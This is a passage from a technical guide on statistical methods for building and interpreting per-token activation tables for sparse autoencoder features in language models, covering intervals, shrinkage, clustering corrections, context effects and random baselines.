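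A minimum count also tends not to solve the problem, because the least frequent items that meet it still have the noisiest estimates. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) discuss a published list of the baby names that best signal highly educated parents. The list included only names that appeared at least ten times, and they suspect that most of the names at the top appeared exactly ten times or barely more.

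Researchers should try several minimum counts, such as 5, 20 and 100. If " sorry" stays near the top each time, the choice of minimum does not matter much for that token. If each new minimum puts different tokens at the top, with counts just above that minimum, the top of the table is mostly noise.

### Intervals for firing rates

The textbook standard error for a proportion, $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, is unsuitable for firing rates because it is zero when the rate $r$ is 100%. The rare name was active at both of its occurrences, so its interval would run from 100% to 100%.

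The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every long-run rate that is compatible with the observed rate at the chosen confidence level, and its ends are

$$\frac{r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. Two active occurrences out of two give 34% to 100%, and 320 out of 400 give 76% to 84%. One out of one gives 21% to 100%, and none out of one gives 0% to 79%, so a token that occurs once says little about the feature whether it was active or not.

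Sorting by the lower end of the interval puts " sorry" well above the rare name, although its observed rate is lower. The lower end for a type that is active at every occurrence is $n/(n+3.84)$, so it needs about a dozen occurrences to match " sorry". This ordering ranks rare tokens much lower, which suits researchers who would rather miss a real response than report a false one. The date token "26" still ranks high, because it is active at all 2,000 of its occurrences and the interval for its firing rate is 99.8% to 100%.

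### Shrinkage toward the overall mean

Instead of excluding rare tokens, a researcher can pull their means toward the mean over all positions, $m_0$:

$$\tilde m = \frac{n}{n+c}\,m + \frac{c}{n+c}\,m_0$$

This is equivalent to adding $c$ imaginary occurrences with the average activation. The more real occurrences a token has, the less they matter. With $c = 20$ and the overall mean of 0.012, the four tokens in the apology example change as follows:

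| Token type | Occurrences | Weight on own mean | Observed mean | Shrunken mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " sorry" | 400 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| "26" | 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| rare name | 2 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.56 |
| double newline | 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The order depends on the constant. With $c = 1$, the rare name would still lead, at 4.00 to 3.99. The constant should therefore come from the data. The best value is the ratio of two variances,

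$$c = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of activations within a token type and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the long-run means between types. If tokens differ greatly from one another and each is consistent, $c$ is small and the observed means hardly move.

The observed means vary because of both real differences between token types and sampling error. The long-run means are unknown, but subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed means gives an estimate of $\tau^2$, the variance of the long-run means. For example, suppose each token type has 50 occurrences and the average variance within types is 4. The squared standard error is then 4/50 = 0.08. If the observed means have a variance of 0.28, $\tau^2$ is about 0.20 and $c$ is about 4/0.20 = 20.

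Shrinkage goes back to what Wainer calls Kelley's equation, in which the best estimate of a true value lies between the observed value and the mean of its group. The researcher chooses the group. If a feature responds weakly to names in general, shrinking a rare name's mean activation toward the mean for all names is more accurate than shrinking it toward the mean for all tokens.

Shrinkage can also hide a token whose mean really is high. If the rare name's long-run mean is 6, the table will still show 0.56, and readers will probably overlook the name. The formula assumes that all token types have the same variance, but in the example the standard deviation for " sorry" is five times that for the newline. Using a separate variance for each type would fix this for common tokens, but a rare token has too few occurrences to estimate its own variance.

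### Many comparisons, and fresh text

If no token type differs from the feature's average, testing 10,000 of them at the usual 5% error rate should produce about 500 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005. A token then has to be about 4.56 standard errors from the average to count as different, instead of 1.96. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict, sorts the $T$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position $i$ at which $p_{(i)} \le 0.05\,i/T$, and counts the tokens up to that position as different. On average, at most about 5% of those tokens should be false positives.

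The number of tests should include tests on features that the researcher looked at and dropped. Someone who searched 1,000 features for an interesting top token made ten million comparisons, which raises the Bonferroni threshold to about 5.8 standard errors. Both methods also depend on correct standard errors, so neither works if the p-values were computed by counting copies as independent data.

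The most direct way to avoid selection bias is to choose the tokens on one half of the conversations and measure them on the other half. Because the second half was not used to choose the tokens, an ordinary confidence interval works for any single token chosen this way. Each conversation has to stay entirely in one half, so that related occurrences do not end up in both. Halving the data raises standard errors by about 40%, and a very rare token may not occur in the second half.

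Miller gives a formula for planning how many test questions a comparison needs, and a simple version of it works for tokens. To detect a difference of size $\delta$ from a fixed reference value 80% of the time, at a 5% error rate, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent occurrences. For a standard deviation of 2.5 and a difference of 0.5, that is 196. With the Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 tokens in place of 1.96, it is about 730. The rare name occurs twice per million tokens, so even 196 occurrences would take about 98 million tokens of text. It is usually cheaper to write or search for sentences that contain the name, although the results then describe those sentences rather than the original text.

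Fresh text does not help if it uses the same template, because the date token would have an activation of exactly 0.6 in the second half too, and its result would look perfectly confirmed.

### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe and colleagues developed a method that handles rare and common words together. They wanted to find the words that distinguished Democrats from Republicans in Senate speeches about abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted each word's share of Republican speech from its share of Democratic speech, common words such as "to", "and", "the" and "of" ranked highest. When they used ratios of odds, obscure words such as "bankruptcy" ranked highest. Token tables have the same two problems when researchers rank by total activation, which favors common tokens, or by firing rate, which favors rare ones.

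They also rejected the common practice of deleting function words, which led the list only because they were frequent. Deleting them removed "her", which clearly matters in a debate about abortion, and moved up "Senate", which was also merely frequent. Deleting newlines from a token table has the same drawback, since the next most common token takes their place.

Their method adds a prior count to each word, as if they had already seen some ordinary text, and then divides the difference in log-odds by its standard error. It carries over to a feature if the two groups are active and inactive positions instead of two parties. For a token type with $k$ active occurrences out of $n$, in a text with $K$ active positions out of $N$, the difference in log-odds is

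$$\delta = \log\frac{k+\alpha}{K+\alpha_0-k-\alpha} \;-\; \log\frac{(n-k)+\alpha}{(N-K)+\alpha_0-(n-k)-\alpha}$$

and its standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\delta) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{k+\alpha} + \frac{1}{(n-k)+\alpha}}$$

The total size of the prior is $\alpha_0$, and each token gets a part of it in proportion to its frequency, $\alpha = \alpha_0\,n/N$. The ratio $z = \delta/\text{SE}(\delta)$ is the score. With a prior of 10,000 tokens in each group, the apology example gives:

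| Token type | Prior count | Difference in log-odds | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| double newline | 500 | 1.25 | 0.019 | 67 |
| " sorry" | 4 | 5.28 | 0.12 | 43 |
| "26" | 20 | 8.63 | 0.22 | 38 |
| rare name | 0.02 | 8.53 | 7.1 | 1.2 |

The rare name falls below the usual threshold of 1.96 even without a minimum count. But the newline ranks first again, because $z$ measures how certain a difference is, and with enough occurrences even a small difference becomes very certain. It makes more sense to use $z$ to exclude unreliable tokens and then sort the rest by the difference in log-odds, which puts " sorry" far above the newline.

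Monroe and colleagues based their prior on Senate speech about all topics and gave it the weight of 500 words per party per day. This prior removed common words such as "the", "of" and "be" from the Republican top twenty and brought in words such as "infant" and "brutal". It had almost no effect on topics with much more speech, so the prior's weight has to suit the amount of data.

The method is quick to compute, but it has no clear cutoff between words that matter and words that do not. For that purpose, Monroe and colleagues recommend a different prior, which sets most differences to exactly zero but takes much more computation. When applied to features, both versions use only active counts, not activation strength. They also treat every occurrence as independent, which is why the date token still has a $z$ of 38.

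### The design effect for common tokens

Two newlines in the same conversation share a topic, a writer and much of the text before them, so if the feature is active at one, it is more likely to be active at the other. The second newline therefore adds less information than a newline from a new conversation would.

The size of this loss follows from the variance of a sum. Suppose each of $C$ conversations contains $m$ occurrences of a token (in this part, $m$ is a number of occurrences, not a mean). Each activation has variance $\sigma^2$, any two in the same conversation have correlation $r$, and activations in different conversations are uncorrelated. The sum over one conversation has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms:

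$$\text{Var(sum)} = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\,\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

Adding up the $C$ conversations and dividing by the square of the total count, $n = Cm$, gives the variance of the mean:

$$\text{Var(mean)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

The first factor is the ordinary squared standard error. Statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. Dividing the number of occurrences by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent occurrences that would give the same standard error.

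In the apology example, the 2,000 conversations contain 50,000 double newlines, an average of 25 each. If the correlation within a conversation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so the 50,000 newlines give about as much information as 8,600 independent ones. The standard error of their mean rises from 0.0022 to 0.0054. If the same correction applied to the log-odds table, the newline's $z$ would fall from 67 to about 28, below that of " sorry".

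A small correlation can thus matter a lot when a token is common. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the two limits on the effective sample size for patients grouped by medical practice. The effective sample size is the number of patients if there is no correlation, and the number of practices if all patients in a practice are identical. For the newlines, the limits are 50,000 and 2,000.

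Conversations also differ in length. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the average group size for $m$ if sizes vary little, and the largest to be cautious. The derivation above suggests a value in between, the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total count, so a few very long conversations can dominate the uncertainty. For example, if half the conversations had 5 newlines and half had 45, the average would be 25, but this value would be 41, and the design effect would be 9 instead of 5.8.

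The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. In educational studies, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to the same guide, but activations could behave differently, and each token and feature will have its own value. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* first estimates the design effect $D$ as the ratio of the variance with grouping to the variance without, then computes the correlation as $r = (D-1)/(m-1)$.

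### Resampling whole conversations

In practice there is no need to estimate the correlation separately. Miller gives a standard error that takes it directly from the data. For a token table, with $a_{ic}$ as the $i$-th activation in conversation $c$ and $\bar a$ as the overall mean for the token, it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (a_{ic}-\bar a)\Big)^2}$$

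The formula adds the deviations within each conversation before squaring the sum. If the deviations in a conversation mostly have the same sign, the sum is large and the standard error grows. Unrelated deviations tend to cancel, so the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on test results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so a researcher can't guess the ratio from a test's format alone. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.88. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which, with ten versions of each problem, implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem.

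*Bootstrapping* gives the same kind of answer by simulation and works for any statistic in the table:

1. Draw 2,000 conversations at random from the original 2,000, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute every token's statistics, and the ranking, from all the occurrences in the drawn conversations.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. For each token, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

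Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain mean, because the formula is enough, but accepts it for complicated statistics, which include enrichment and rank. The bootstrap can show, for example, whether a token is in the top twenty in 95% of resamples or in only 40%. Each resample must draw whole conversations, because drawing single occurrences would break up the groups and reproduce the error that the method should correct. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for test results, includes established methods for grouped data of this type.

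Neither method is reliable for tokens that appear in only a few conversations. If the rare name's two occurrences come from different conversations, about 14% of the resamples will contain neither, and the others will give means between 2 and 10, although the long-run mean could be outside that range. If both come from one conversation, every resample that contains the name will give 6.0, and the interval will have zero width. A token therefore needs a minimum number of conversations as well as occurrences, because a name that one user typed 300 times could otherwise pass.

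### Why distinct contexts also need counting

The date token "26" occurs once in each conversation, so $m = 1$ and the design effect is 1 whatever the correlation. The effective sample size would be 2,000. The clustered standard error is zero because every deviation is zero, and the bootstrap returns 0.6 each time. All three methods make "26" look like the most precisely measured token in the table.

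The derivation of the design effect assumes that activations in different conversations are uncorrelated, but the date line's activations are copies of a single measurement. The zero-width interval correctly implies that more conversations with this template and date would give 0.6 again, but it gives no information about how the feature responds to "26" elsewhere.

A table should also include each token's number of *distinct contexts*, meaning distinct sequences of tokens from the start of the input up to and including the occurrence. A program can compute this by hashing each sequence and counting the distinct hashes. The token "26" has 2,000 occurrences but only one distinct context, so its sample size is one and its standard error is undefined.

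The number of distinct contexts for double newlines depends on where the newlines occur. With the default Llama 3.1 template, the 6,000 newlines in the shared opening would have only three distinct contexts. If the other 44,000 all follow different text, there would be 44,003 contexts in total. If one of the three fixed places supplied 2,000 of the 2,500 active newlines, counting each context once would leave 501 active newlines out of 44,003, and the firing rate would fall from 5% to 1.1%.

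The number of distinct contexts is an upper limit on the number of independent observations, because contexts can differ in ways that barely affect the activation. A system message that contains the user's name produces a new context for every user, but the activation at the next template newline may stay almost the same. Researchers can group these near-copies by template version, date and system message. If the activations vary much more between groups than within them, the groups are the right unit for resampling.

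A rough formula shows why more conversations cannot make up for too few contexts. Suppose the occurrences fall evenly into $q$ groups of similar contexts, with variance $\sigma_b^2$ between the groups and $\sigma_w^2$ within them:

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_b^2}{q} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}$$

More occurrences reduce only the second term. For "26", the second term is already zero, and a single group gives no way to estimate the first.

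*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found this pattern in probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël built 36 directions for each model, keeping the task text the same and changing only the surrounding wording. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37.

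Noël then estimated how reliably such a probe's score can rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1 where researchers conventionally want at least 0.80. Adding test items without limit under one fixed wording would raise the reliability only to 0.021, while adding wordings without limit would raise it to 0.541. These estimates come from four models of the Qwen2.5 family. On two other families, wording again caused more variation than items did, but the sizes differed. The study scores whole models instead of tokens, so its numbers do not apply to a token table. The sampling problem has the same structure, though, because a thousand conversations in one template are a thousand items in one wording.

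### Columns for a token table

A table with the following columns lets readers recognise both rare tokens and repeated ones. The example assumes that the 400 occurrences of " sorry" come from 250 conversations, with a correlation of 0.5 within a conversation, and that the two rare names come from different conversations.

| Token type | Occurrences | Conversations | Distinct contexts | Active count | Mean | 95% interval |
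|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " sorry" | 400 | 250 | 400 | 320 | 4.0 | 3.7 to 4.3 |
| double newline | 50,000 | 2,000 | 44,003 | 2,500 | 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| "26" | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.6 | none (one context) |
| rare name | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.0 | −45 to 57 |

The interval for the newline is narrow, but it is computed from a mix of template and ordinary newlines. Separate rows for the two would be more informative, since the three contexts in the shared opening account for 12% of the occurrences.

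The caption should give the activity threshold, the method used to compute the intervals, and any excluded tokens. Such details can affect results more than the amount of data. Noël tried 12 ways of processing the text that all fitted a published description. They differed in details such as whether to drop the start token and whitespace tokens before averaging, and which newline characters the prompt file used. The choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the scores, more than any other source in the study.

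## How to separate the effect of a token from the effect of its context

Even a precisely measured mean for a token can result from different patterns of activation. If double newlines average 0.10 on a feature, the feature may respond weakly to all of them, or strongly in some conversations and hardly at all in the rest. The second pattern suggests that double newlines hold information about the surrounding text. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers have to separate the variation associated with the token from that associated with its context.

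### An activation as a sum of parts

One way to do this is to write each activation as a sum:

$$a_{ci} = \mu + \alpha_t + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ci}$$

Here $a_{ci}$ is the activation at position $i$ of conversation $c$, and $t$ is the token type at that position. The overall mean is $\mu$, the token effect is $\alpha_t$, the context effect is $\beta_c$, and the remainder is $\varepsilon_{ci}$. This is a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA). *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits whole activation vectors in a similar way, but uses position in the text instead of token type.

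In the apology example, the overall mean is 0.012 and the newline's mean is 0.10, so a simple estimate of the newline's token effect is the difference, 0.088. The same subtraction can mislead for a word like " sorry", which occurs mainly in conversations that contain an apology, because the word's mean also includes the context effect of those conversations. Fitting all the token and context effects together by least squares corrects for this, because the other tokens in those conversations help to estimate the context effect.

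The sum also assumes that a context shifts every token by the same amount. Suppose the newline averages 0.42 in conversations with an apology and 0.02 in the others, while the comma averages 0.03 and 0.01. The apology adds 0.40 at newlines but 0.02 at commas. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. The formula has no term for it, so it ends up in the remainder. Interactions are likely in language models because attention can gather information at some tokens more than at others.

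The size of the remainder is therefore worth reporting. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures the share of variance in a model's activation vectors that the current task and token together leave unexplained. In its three experiments, task and token explained most of the variance late in the context. The paper separately tests whether their effects are additive.

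### The share of variance due to token type

The share of a feature's variance that goes with token type is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_t n_t\,(m_t - m_0)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - m_0)^2}$$

where $n_t$ and $m_t$ are the count and mean of type $t$, and $m_0$ is the overall mean. The numerator measures how far the token means lie from the overall mean, and the denominator does the same for the individual activations. The four token types in the apology example contribute these amounts:

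| Token type | Between types | Within the type | Share due to type |
|---|---|---|---|
| double newline | 387 | 12,500 | 3% |
| " sorry" | 6,360 | 2,490 | 72% |
| "26" | 691 | 0 | 100% |
| rare name | 72 | 32 | 69% |

A token's activation can be predicted well from knowing that the token is " sorry", but hardly at all from knowing that it is a newline. Across the four token types together, token identity explains about a third of the variation in activation.

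The 69% for the rare name means little because it comes from only two measurements. If the name had occurred only once, its mean would equal its activation and its share would be 100%. The same is true of every token type that occurs once, and most types in a text are rare.

Even if token type has no effect, each type adds about $\sigma^2$ to the numerator, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations, regardless of how often the type occurs. With $T$ types and $N$ positions, this bias produces a share of about $T/N$ by chance. That is 5% for 50,000 types in a million tokens, but 25% for 5,000 types in 20,000 tokens.

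The remedy is to compute the token means on one set of conversations, A, and test them on another set, B:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i\in B}(a_i - \hat m_{t(i)})^2}{\sum_{i\in B}(a_i - \hat m_0)^2}$$

The mean for the token type at position $i$, $\hat m_{t(i)}$, and the overall mean, $\hat m_0$, are both estimated from A. If token type has no effect, a mean based on $n$ occurrences predicts new activations with an average squared error of $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$, compared with about $\sigma^2$ for the overall mean. For a type that occurs only once in A, the error is therefore about twice as large, which pushes the result below zero rather than above it. Shrinking the type means toward the overall mean avoids most of this extra error. Types that do not occur in A get the overall mean.

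Researchers should leave the shared opening out of this calculation or count each distinct context once, because held-out conversations don't correct for a shared template.

Researchers should also compute the share from the feature's own activations rather than from whole vectors, because one direction can dominate a whole vector. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single direction held 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 of Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, but only 11% in the last layer. In a vision model where one direction held 96.2% of the variance, sparse autoencoders left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3% of the part that the paper counts as content.

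Some papers instead measure how much of a feature's total activation falls on a few tokens. Ma and colleagues computed the fraction that falls on the 30 tokens with the highest mean activation. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of their top-ranked features had more than half of their activation on those 30 tokens. For the same model and layer, this fraction was generally lower on one dataset than on the other, so it depends on the text as well as the feature. It can also miss common tokens. In the apology example, newlines hold 42% of the total activation, but their mean is only 0.10, so they could easily fall outside the top 30.

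High concentration on a few tokens is not a sign of an artefact either. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how widely each feature's active positions spread over the vocabulary. The most concentrated of the features that reappeared when they repeated the training responded to single words or tight groups of synonyms, while the most concentrated of those that did not reappear included features for punctuation and formatting.

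### The same token in different contexts

The most direct test is to keep the token fixed and change the context. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 conversations contain an apology, and each of the 2,000 has 25 double newlines.

| Token type | Mean with apology | Mean without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| double newline | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| "26" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The newline's overall mean is still 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10, as before, but nearly all of it comes from a fifth of the conversations. To judge the difference of 0.40, one first averages the newlines in each conversation, since newlines from the same conversation are not independent. If these averages have a standard deviation of 0.18 within each group, the standard error is

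$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18^2}{400} + \frac{0.18^2}{1600}} \approx 0.01$$

The difference is about 40 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The date token must have the same mean in both groups because it comes before anything the user wrote. In this example, only the newline's activation reflects the context, although the date has the higher mean activation.

Pooling all the newlines can make the context effect look too small. If three of the 25 were in the shared opening of a Llama template, the other 22 would have to differ by 0.45 on average to produce the same overall difference. Newlines before the apology also dilute the result. Suppose each apology conversation has ten newlines before the apology, with a mean activation of 0.06, and fifteen after it, with a mean of 0.66. The overall mean is still 0.42, but the activation rises only after the apology. If the earlier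 newlines had been just as high, the feature might be responding to the topic, or the model might be predicting the apology.

Even a large difference shows only that the newline reflects something that differs between the groups. Conversations with apologies probably contain more complaints, and they may be longer. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* when they compared responses that human raters had preferred with ones they had rejected. The rejected responses had higher activations on features for crime and violence, but also on features for formal language and quoted speech. The last two seemed unrelated to safety, and the researchers traced them to the rejected responses being longer. Matching the conversations on length and topic reduces such problems, and comparing newlines before and after the apology in the same conversation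 removes many of them.

The grouping should also not depend on the feature, because sorting conversations by the feature's own activation will produce a difference at newlines even if the feature has nothing to do with apologies.

The same comparison works for words. If a feature's activation on " sorry" is high in "I'm sorry I missed your call" but low in "the house was in a sorry state", the feature responds to apologies. If the activation is equally high in both, the feature responds to the word itself.

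### Subtracting a token baseline

Comparing contexts for each token type is slow when a table has thousands of them, so many researchers prefer to subtract a baseline for each type and look at what remains. The simplest baseline is the token type's mean. After subtraction, newlines in the apology conversations average 0.42 − 0.10 = 0.32, newlines in the other conversations average −0.08, and every "26" in the date line has a value of exactly zero.

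Subtracting the token mean helps find unusual occurrences of a token, but it prevents ranking token types. If the means come from the same text, every type averages zero afterwards. The token " sorry" loses its mean of 4.0, although that mean is the best evidence that the feature concerns apology. When a feature represents a word, which is not rare, subtraction removes the response the researcher is looking for. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found dense SAE features that depend on a token's part of speech, and subtraction would remove part of these features' legitimate response too.

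A token's mean also depends on how often each context occurs. If 80% of the conversations contained an apology, the newline's mean would be 0.34, and subtracting it would leave 0.08 at newlines in those conversations. The context effect would look four times smaller, even though the feature and the newlines were the same. A better baseline is the token's mean over a fixed reference text that does not focus on the concept.

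Researchers can get another baseline without reference text by running the model on just the start token followed by the token of interest, and recording the activation at the token of interest. Including the start token keeps the token of interest out of the first position, where massive activations are common.

This baseline is unreliable for newlines. In a model like Llama 2 7B, the first newline can have massive activations too, so the baseline would be extreme and would not fit later newlines. A newline in that position is also unusual, because newlines normally end a sentence or a header.

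Neither baseline accounts for signal left over from the last few tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* found that after a feature becomes active, the signal along its direction persists in the model's vectors at later tokens. A newline two tokens after " sorry" may therefore have a high activation only because it is close to that word. Comparing newlines at different distances from the word would show how quickly the activation fades.

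*Priors in Time* (2025) divides activations differently, into a part that correlates with the preceding text and a new part that does not. This differs from separating context from token, because when a token is easy to guess, as every token in a fixed date line is, much of what it contributes may fall into the first part.

### Sparse autoencoders with a table of token baselines

The baseline can also be included when training the features. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue in *Tokenized SAEs* that ordinary SAEs use many of their features to memorise common tokens, because short sequences of common tokens are heavily overrepresented in the training data. In a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, they estimate that 35–45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

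Their remedy adds a lookup table to the decoder, with one learned vector for each token type:

$$f(a_t) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a_t - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat a_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(a_t) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

In these equations, $a_t$ is the model's whole vector at a token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ is the reconstruction. Training starts the table from the vector each token has when it comes directly after the start token. Since the table supplies what is typical of the token, encoding it in the features does less to improve the reconstruction.

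With the table, the SAEs needed about 25% fewer active features to reach the same reconstruction quality. They also trained six to ten times faster on GPT-2. In Pythia 1.4B, replacing the model's vectors with the reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 4.5% at layer 12, versus 7.6% for an ordinary SAE. At layer 20, the increases were 12.1% and 15.5%. Fewer than 5% of the features responded strongly to any single token on its own.

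Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each SAE on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which SAE each feature came from. The average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for the TopK type. They call this evidence preliminary because the samples were small.

The table reduces the reward for token-bound features but does not prevent them, because the encoder still receives the whole vector, including the part typical of the token. The new features included one for punctuation directly after other punctuation, and some that activated only near a period, newline or comma.

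Dooms and Wilhelm experimented on models without chat tuning. In a chat model, a single table entry for the double newline would have to cover both paragraph breaks and the newlines after role headers. Separate entries would probably work better, but they did not test this.

Tabulating activations by the current token can hide what a feature responds to. One feature in their survey of ordinary SAEs activates on whatever token follows "sorry" or "apologize". A table of its activations by current token might list the comma, " for" and perhaps a newline. Subtracting token means would not reveal the rule, but grouping the activations by the previous token would.

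### Comparison with other tokens and random directions

A difference of 0.40 at newlines is easier to interpret alongside the differences for other tokens and directions. Tokens of similar frequency, such as the comma and the period, are the natural first comparison. If activations at those tokens also differ by about 0.40 between the two groups of conversations, the feature responds to the conversation as a whole and the newline has no special role.

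Shuffling the labels shows how large a difference chance produces. If a researcher repeatedly picks 400 of the 2,000 conversations at random and calls them the apology group, the newline's difference will typically be around 0.013.

Random directions show how large a difference between the groups to expect along an arbitrary direction. Let $\Delta$ be the average vector at newlines in apology conversations minus the average in the others. For a feature that is a plain projection onto a unit vector $\hat w$, the groups differ by $\Delta\cdot\hat w$. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, this difference typically has size $\|\Delta\|/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.05 if $\Delta$ has length 3 and $d$ is 4,096. A difference of 0.40 is then roughly eight times what an arbitrary direction would show. If random directions often reached 0.40, we could conclude little about the apology direction from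 the result.

When a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, random directions that follow the same pattern of variation are a stronger baseline than uniformly random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs whose decoder directions were random and fixed. These SAEs explained 43% of the variance in one layer of Gemma 2 2B when the directions were uniformly random, and 57% when they matched the model's variation.

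A comparison that finds no difference is informative only if the method could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable sign that models use different computations for common and rare tokens. They also checked their method on small models they had trained to follow two different rules, and it detected the difference. For a token table, a direction already known to depend on context can serve as the same kind of check.

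### Randomised models and partly random autoencoders

A stricter baseline replaces the trained model with one that has random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on both versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model then described each feature from its strongest examples and used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the feature.

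In the largest model, these scores overlapped for the trained and randomised versions, while in smaller models the trained version scored higher. Scores were near chance only for a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A feature can therefore have a clear description even if the model has learned nothing.

Another measurement did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how evenly each feature's activation was spread over token types in its strongest examples. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones, where many features were tied to one or a few tokens. A randomised model can still carry information about which token is present if its token vectors are consistent, and that is enough to produce a neat table of per-token activations.

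The result supports looking at context effects as well as token tables, but a context effect does not prove learning. Attention with random weights still mixes earlier vectors into the newline's vector, so that vector might differ slightly after an apology even in an untrained model. To use an untrained model as a baseline, a researcher has to derive a new apology direction from it, because the trained model's direction has no meaning in the untrained one.

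Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random in three baselines. The first had a fixed random decoder. The second, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature.

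According to the paper's summary, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability where fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing uses the single most predictive feature to classify texts, and causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact and leave others alone. These figures do not all come from the same baseline, as the detailed results for one SAE type in Gemma 2 2B show:

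| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. Across all the layers and models tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on variance explained. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself.

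The random encoder is the most relevant case for token tables because the encoder determines where a feature is active. About 30% of the random encoder's features still scored above 0.7 for interpretability. One coherent feature from the partly random SAEs was for future events and deadlines. A plausible label and a consistent list of top tokens are therefore weak evidence that training produced the feature. The study did not examine chat templates or compare the same token across contexts, so it does not show how a random encoder would perform in such a comparison.

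The same paper suggests another reason why common tokens have so many features. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, most of them rare, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Features trained on more than one token

Several recent methods try to train features that depend less on single tokens. The temporal SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20% of their features for high-level content. An extra term in the training objective pushes the activations of these features to be similar at neighbouring tokens and different between unrelated texts. The other 80% can change from token to token.

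In Gemma 2 2B, the largest jumps between neighbouring tokens averaged 0.10 for the high-level features, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding part of an SAE without the extra term. Reconstruction was equally good. The temporal SAEs were clearly better at identifying a text's subject and lost little accuracy on parts of speech. But there was a trade-off when Bhalla and colleagues matched each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour. Accuracy at recognising which text a token came from rose by 0.11, while accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10.

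They also joined unrelated passages together and found that some features from one passage stayed active in the next. Smooth features can therefore make a newline look relevant to a topic that is no longer being discussed. Smooth features also make token tables less useful. If a feature is equally active on every token of an apology, the newline and " sorry" have the same activation there, so ranking passages is more informative than ranking tokens.

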